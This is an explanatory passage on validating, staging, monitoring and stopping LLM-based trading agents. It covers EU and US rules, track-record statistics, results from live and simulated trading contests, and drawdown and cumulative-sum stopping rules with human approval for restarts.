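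Even then, validators can miss an event that has no precedent. The 2011 guidance partly addressed this by asking for tests outside the range of ordinary expectations. The 2026 section on testing mentions other samples, periods, assumptions and methods, but not extreme scenarios. A bank should still require those tests. Both versions also warn that several models may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail together, which would apply to a bank that trains all its agents in one simulator.

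Responsibility may also become unclear when software takes over decisions. According to American Banker, individual models have named owners and validators under the 2011 guidance, but it is uncertain who answers for an agent. A firm can solve part of this by naming one person who approves the agent's use and another who can stop it, but this helps little unless they have enough time and knowledge to judge the evidence.

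The guidance applies to banks, but many of the firms most likely to use trading agents are hedge funds and proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money). A hedge fund's losses can threaten its lenders and other traders, as Long-Term Capital Management's did. This weakens the argument that funds can be left out because they mostly risk the money of wealthy investors, who can look after themselves.

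Those lenders and investors can ask for a validation report even though no regulator requires one. A bank that lends to a fund could set a lower borrowing limit for an agent that nobody outside the development team has reviewed. US brokers must also apply risk controls to a fund's orders, but these controls don't check whether the fund's strategy makes sense.

At \$150,000, an outside review costs 0.15% of a \$100 million fund but six times the value of a \$25,000 account. The owner of the small account can still ask someone who did not build the agent to recalculate a sample of its trades from raw data. They should agree beforehand that the agent will not trade if the numbers don't match.

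## Trying the agent with real money and deciding when to stop

After an agent passes independent review, a firm still has to test it in the live market, and can limit the cost of mistakes by doing this in stages. The firm first runs the agent without sending orders, then lets it trade with pretend money, then with a little real money. It adds more only under conditions it wrote down beforehand. Even a skilled agent usually needs years of trading to show that its profits aren't luck, so the early stages mainly test its data, orders and costs.

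### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | New information | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Running without orders | Late, missing or corrected data; differences from the backtest | Whether the orders work |
| Paper trading | Rejected orders, wrong position records, failed safeguards | Real fills and costs |
| Small capital | Slippage, fees and the broker's conduct | The effect of large orders |
| Growth | Market impact, and rivals who notice the agent | Events that have not happened yet |

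At first, the agent receives live data and records the trades it would have made, but places no orders. The next day, the developer runs the backtest over the previous day and compares its inputs with those the live agent received. Any difference means that the backtest used data the live agent did not have, or the reverse.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a fault that this comparison would catch. A simple rule bought shares after good company news and sold short after bad news. It earned 32.0 basis points per trade in a backtest that matched headlines to prices by date. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, and the backtest traded on them at that day's closing price. When Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade.

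Comparing decisions works less well for language models because they can answer the same question differently. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of recorded market situations and had them choose a trade three times in each. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models changed theirs in about 90% to 95%.

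Paper trading also tests the software that handles orders. Barton and colleagues run a platform where most agents trade pretend money at live prices. During one 48-hour period, a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. The agents had done nothing wrong, and a backtest would not have revealed the problem.

Costs are harder to test this way. The same platform charged no slippage and no *funding*, the regular payments between buyers and sellers of perpetual futures. It also closed losing positions only after the price had moved about twice as far as a real exchange would have allowed. In the crypto trial by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, slippage was about six times as large with real money as in paper trading.

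A small real-money account reveals those costs, to which the owner should add the cost of running the model. Barton and colleagues paid \$203.61 to run Claude Fable 5 on 416 market situations and \$8.25 to run a Qwen model on them. At those rates, seven decisions per trading day would cost about \$860 a year with Claude, or 3.5% of a \$25,000 account, and \$35 with Qwen, or 0.1%. *Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging agents by whether their decisions earn more than they cost to make.

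The conditions for adding capital should be ones that a short trial can measure. For example, a firm might require 60 trading days without an unexplained difference between its records and the broker's. It might also require average slippage over 1,600 orders to be no more than 1 basis point above the forecast. A few months of profit should not be enough, because they could easily be due to luck.

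Each increase also tests the forecast of market impact. The square-root formula predicts that when orders become four times as large, impact doubles, for example from 3 basis points to 6. If it rises to 10 instead, the firm should return to the smaller size and find out why.

### Controlled deployment under EU law

The EU requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to follow a version of this process. The rules, known as RTS 6, are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) and have applied since January 2018. A firm must test an algorithm in an environment separate from the one it trades in. Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of trading venues. The preamble calls for these limits to be cautious and for closer monitoring of newly introduced algorithms.

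Under RTS 6, a person chosen by senior management must authorise each deployment and each substantial update. The firm must also validate its algorithms every year and check that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. RTS 6 does not prescribe a period of paper trading or a minimum track record, and a firm can comply even if its agent loses money. Its testing rules exempt algorithms that only make investment decisions, if people carry out the trades by hand.

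These requirements appear to be unchanged in the EU. The UK has its own version, which the FCA last updated in October 2025. In February 2026, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued a briefing for national supervisors that covers AI, among other topics. It is not binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

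According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms must test each strategy before deployment and after any material change. A firm whose agent retrains every week therefore needs to decide in advance how large a change in behaviour counts as material.

### How long a track record has to be

A live Sharpe ratio is as uncertain as a backtested one, with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{Y}$ after $Y$ years if the returns are independent and follow the same bell curve throughout. The measured ratio must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a measured ratio of 1 needs $1.96^2$, or about 3.8, years of trading. The 2.7 years given for a clean backtest comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the ratio is above zero.

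After 3.8 years, an agent with a true ratio of 1 still has only a 50% chance of passing, because its measured ratio is as likely to be below 1 as above it. A firm that wants an 80% chance of recognising such an agent has to wait about twice as long.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 |
| 1 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
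| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Recording the account's value every minute does not shorten the wait, because the average return still depends on the account's starting and final values. Trading more often helps only if the extra trades raise the true Sharpe ratio. A fast agent that makes many independent, profitable trades a day can have a ratio so high that a few months may be enough to confirm it.

A Sharpe ratio measured over a two-week contest has a standard error of about 5. Suppose eight agents compete, one with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and seven with no skill, and their results are independent. The skilled agent has about a 16% chance of the highest Sharpe ratio, compared with 12.5% if it had no skill.

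Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. A developer who tests an agent with no skill at the end of every month for four years has about a 32% chance of finding at least one "significant" result, good or bad. Barton and colleagues reported that one of their p-values (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data came in. A firm should choose the date of the test in advance or demand stronger evidence at each check.

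### Live trials with real money

The best-known public trial is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first round, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six language models each traded \$10,000 of real money in cryptocurrency futures. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives these results:

| Model | Profit or loss |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +\$2,232 |
| DeepSeek | +\$489 |
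| Claude Sonnet | −\$3,081 |
| Grok | −\$4,531 |
| Gemini | −\$5,671 |
| ChatGPT | −\$6,267 |

Together the models lost 28% of their money. Qwen paid \$1,654 in fees, or 17% of its starting capital, in just over two weeks. But fees do not explain the largest losses, since Gemini lost more than four times the \$1,331 it paid in fees. Qwen's win was very risky. Its account had doubled by 27 October and then lost almost 40% of its value in a week.

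ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the same two winners but different balances for the other four models. Neither report compares the models' results with the return from holding the coins.

The second round ran for two weeks from 20 November 2025 and used tokens that track US technology shares. Eight models each entered four contests, with \$10,000 per contest. Together they lost about a third of the \$320,000, and only six of the 32 results were profitable, according to a Bloomberg article carried by ThinkAdvisor. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that the best model, Grok 4.20, returned 34.6% in one contest but 12.1% across all four. Grok made 158 trades in its best contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions.

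The 32 results come from the same two weeks and a handful of shares, so they are much weaker evidence than 32 independent trials. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, concluded that language models "can't really make money by themselves" without elaborate supporting software. Nof1 is developing such software for small investors, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

A larger real-money trial ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026 on DX Terminal Pro, another platform run by Barton and colleagues. Customers funded 3,505 accounts, in which copies of one Qwen model traded 12 *memecoins* (cryptocurrencies based on jokes). Only 16.2% of the accounts made a profit, and the typical account lost about half its value. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and then selling a coin cost 4.6%, and the platform periodically eliminated the weakest coin. An agent that lost money under those conditions could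 still do well in an ordinary market.

The trial also produced a clear case of crowding when 1,544 accounts bought the same coin within an hour on 1 March. A developer who plans to sell many copies of one agent should expect them to compete for the same trades.

Hong Kong University's business school had ten models trade currencies for six weeks. Jiang, Li and colleagues report in *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* that Qwen, Kimi and Seed had the highest returns. GLM and GPT roughly broke even, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude had larger losses. The study's summary describes live trading but does not specify whether the money was real. The standard error over six weeks is about 2.9, so the order of the models could easily change in another six weeks.

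### Live prices without real money

Other trials use live prices but only simulate the trades. They keep future data from leaking into the test but leave out some or all trading costs.

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. All 21 made between 1.8% and 6.3% on US shares. The S&P 500 rose by about 5% over the same dates, and only GPT-4.1 and o3 beat it by more than half a percentage point. The models' Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.64, but the standard error of one ratio over 50 days is about 2.2, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest ratios. On Polymarket, where people bet on events, only four of the 21 models made money, and doing well with shares did not predict doing well there.

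To check whether the models were only guessing, Yu, Li and You recalculated the returns with each portfolio delayed by one or more days. If the models were using fresh information, the delay should have lowered returns. On Polymarket it lowered them by about 2 percentage points, but with shares, a two-day delay raised them by 0.03 points. The models may have been reacting to news when they traded on Polymarket, but the share result is poor evidence that their daily share trading was worth anything.

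*AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on US shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and most had poor returns. Beating the market was easier in the United States than in China. Some agents did make a profit in Agent Market Arena, another simulated contest that began in 2025. Results there depended more on the software around the model than on the model itself.

The blog Flat Circle compared 11 such contests, some with real money. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. We would expect luck alone to produce a winner in each contest. The low medians are harder to attribute to luck, although many of these contests covered similar months and markets.

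Public contests may also miss successful agents. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects anyone whose agent works to keep quiet about it. Contest agents lack the private data and cheap execution that a large fund could provide.

### Newer models

No public real-money trial seems to have tested the strongest models released since the summer of 2026. The closest evidence comes from backtests and mostly simulated trading.

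Wang tested six small and mid-sized models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in 91 runs. The runs covered 2020, 2022 and 2 January to 11 November 2026. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common investment styles accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant *alpha*, the return left over after allowing for those exposures.

This does not rule out modest skill. An agent's alpha would have needed a Sharpe ratio of about 2.1 to be statistically significant over the 217 trading days of 2026, and two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. But Wang found little sign of skill in individual decisions either. They ranked at the 54th percentile on average against random choices from the same sector on the same day, compared with the 50th expected from guessing.

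The agents were better at following rules. When Wang told a GPT-based agent to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, it cut its share holdings by an average of 30.3 percentage points, and its maximum drawdown fell by 9.4 points. A language model may therefore be useful for carrying out a strategy the developer has already tested.

Barton and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 with two other models on recorded situations in June 2026 and found no measurable difference in decision quality. Agents traded cryptocurrency futures on their main platform from June to August and also lost money. In one week in August, 15% of the agents made a profit, compared with 53% of a sample of human customers on the same exchange. The sample came from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who had already lost their money. Fees accounted for about a third of the agents' losses in the first seven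 weeks.

These agents have done no better with options, whose value can change much faster than the price of the underlying share. *LiveOption* (2026) reports that typical returns were negative in all of its trading tasks.

### Good forecasts and bad trades

Poor forecasting may not explain every trading loss, because some AI systems forecast very well. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025.

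An accurate forecaster can still have no profitable trade to make. Suppose a contract pays \$1 if an event happens, and the event's true probability is 70%. A forecaster who estimates 70% scores well in a contest. But if the contract already costs 70 cents, buying it earns nothing on average, and trading costs turn that into a loss. A trader needs a forecast that is better than the price, and in KellyBench the models' forecasts were worse than the bookmaker's.

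Contest questions also differ from trading decisions. They often concern events weeks or months away, and nobody profits by picking only the questions the forecaster gets wrong. The forecaster does not have to decide how much to stake or when to sell.

Agents handle some of those decisions badly. On Barton and colleagues' platform, the typical position had a leverage of five in both calm and volatile markets. The exchange liquidated (forcibly closed) 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth.

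Barton and colleagues also argue that agents fail to take available profits. About 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within 24 hours of opening, and nearly half of those closed at a loss. But if prices had moved at random with the volatility they report, about 42% of positions would have been 3% ahead at some point. The 43% figure is therefore not evidence that the agents picked good trades and then mishandled them.

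### What the trials can't tell about training

These trials were not designed to test whether training in closed games causes failures in open markets. Developers train most of the models partly on tasks with checkable answers, but the models also differ in size, data and instructions. A fair comparison would use two versions of one model, only one of which had been trained on such tasks.

LiveTradeBench contains a rough version of this comparison, because developers usually give "reasoning" models more training on checkable tasks.

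| Model | Return on US shares | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, standard | 3.5% | −54.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 1.8% | −57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.5% | −4.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 2.1% | −13.2% |

The reasoning model did worse in all four comparisons, but the differences on shares are smaller than the 5.2 points that separated identical agents in Wang's backtest, and Polymarket returns varied far more. The two DeepSeek models also differ in more than their reasoning training. To settle the question, a developer would need to run many copies of both versions on the same live days.

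### Choosing when to stop

A firm should write its stopping rules before the agent starts trading, when nobody has a loss to explain. Hard loss limits protect the account from sudden disasters. The rules here address a slower problem, where the agent keeps working normally but is no longer worth running.

The simplest rule stops the agent when its drawdown reaches a limit $D$. If the agent trades at a constant size, with annual volatility $\sigma$ and a true Sharpe ratio $S$, the average time until this happens is

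$$T=\frac{1}{2S^2}\left(e^{2SD/\sigma}-\frac{2SD}{\sigma}-1\right)$$

years. For an agent with no skill, $T$ is $(D/\sigma)^2$. With a volatility of 10% a year, the formula gives:

| Drawdown limit | Sharpe ratio of 1 | No skill | Sharpe ratio of −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 15% | 8 years | 2.3 years | 1 year |
| 20% | 25 years | 4 years | 1.5 years |

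A 5% limit would stop a good agent almost as quickly as a useless one. A 20% limit would rarely stop a good agent, but a useless one would trade for four years on average before reaching it. An agent with twice the volatility needs limits twice as wide for the same waiting times.

To choose between the limits, the firm can compare the cost of stopping a good agent with the cost of stopping a bad one too late. Suppose the account holds \$1 million, a good agent earns \$100,000 a year, and each false alarm stops it for a month. False alarms then cost about \$2,800 a year more with a 10% limit than with a 15% limit. If the agent's Sharpe ratio falls to −1, the 10% limit saves about \$46,000, so it is worth having if the chance of such a fall is above about 6% a year.

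A *cumulative-sum test* adds up small pieces of evidence that something has got worse. It works well for execution costs. Suppose slippage averages 4 basis points per order, with a standard deviation of 20, and the firm wants to know if the average rises to 8. After each order, it subtracts 6, the midpoint, from the slippage and adds the result to a running total $C$, which never goes below zero:

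$$C_{\text{new}}=\max(0,\;C_{\text{old}}+\text{slippage}-6).$$

If the first three orders have slippage of 10, 2 and 30 basis points, the total goes to 4, 0 and 24. The firm investigates when the total reaches a chosen alarm level. For an agent that sends 20 orders a day, the average waiting times are roughly:

| Alarm level (basis points) | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise from 4 to 8 |
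|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 trading days | 6 trading days |
| 440 | 1 year | 9 trading days |
| 600 | 5 years | 13 trading days |

Raising the alarm level from 300 to 600 makes false alarms 25 times rarer and only about doubles the delay. Slippage also rises when the whole market becomes volatile, so the firm should subtract the cost it would expect in that day's conditions. Otherwise, volatility alone may set off the alarm.

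The same test works much less well on profits. A firm can apply it to the amount by which total profit falls short of a line rising at half the expected rate. If the test is set to give one false alarm every eight years, it takes more than two years to detect a drop in the Sharpe ratio from 1 to zero, only about a month less than the 15% drawdown limit takes. No rule removes the noise in the returns, so firms should also watch costs, rejected orders and forecast errors, although each extra rule adds its own false alarms.

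Different alarms need different responses. A rise in costs might stop the agent from opening positions until someone finds the cause, while reaching the drawdown limit might end the trial.

Rules can also close individual positions. Barton and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every position had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule would have improved the average position's result by 39 basis points, mostly by preventing liquidations. Of the 16 exit rules they tried, 11 clearly improved the results, but none made the agents profitable.

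### Who may restart the agent

Stopping the agent should be easier than restarting it. Anyone on duty should be able to stop it, and some alarms should stop it automatically. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, but its article on this "kill functionality" does not cover who may resume trading. If the firm changes the agent to fix a fault, the rules on updates apply, and a person chosen by senior management must review or authorise the change.

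It makes sense to require the same person's approval for every restart, even when nothing has changed. That person should be as independent of the trading desk as the agent's validators are. They need the power to refuse, the agent's full record and a written explanation of why it stopped. The owner of a small account can ask a friend who understands the rules and has no stake in the result.

If the cause was a software fault, the repaired agent should run without placing orders again, then repeat the later stages. If nobody can find a cause, the loss may be bad luck, but it is also evidence that the agent has lost its edge or never had one. The firm might restart it at half its former size and keep the old losses in its track record.

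Besides a drawdown limit for each run, the firm needs a limit on losses from the original capital that does not reset when the agent restarts. If each restart only sets a new 10% drawdown limit from the current balance, five stops in a row lose 41% of the original capital, even though the agent never exceeds its limit.
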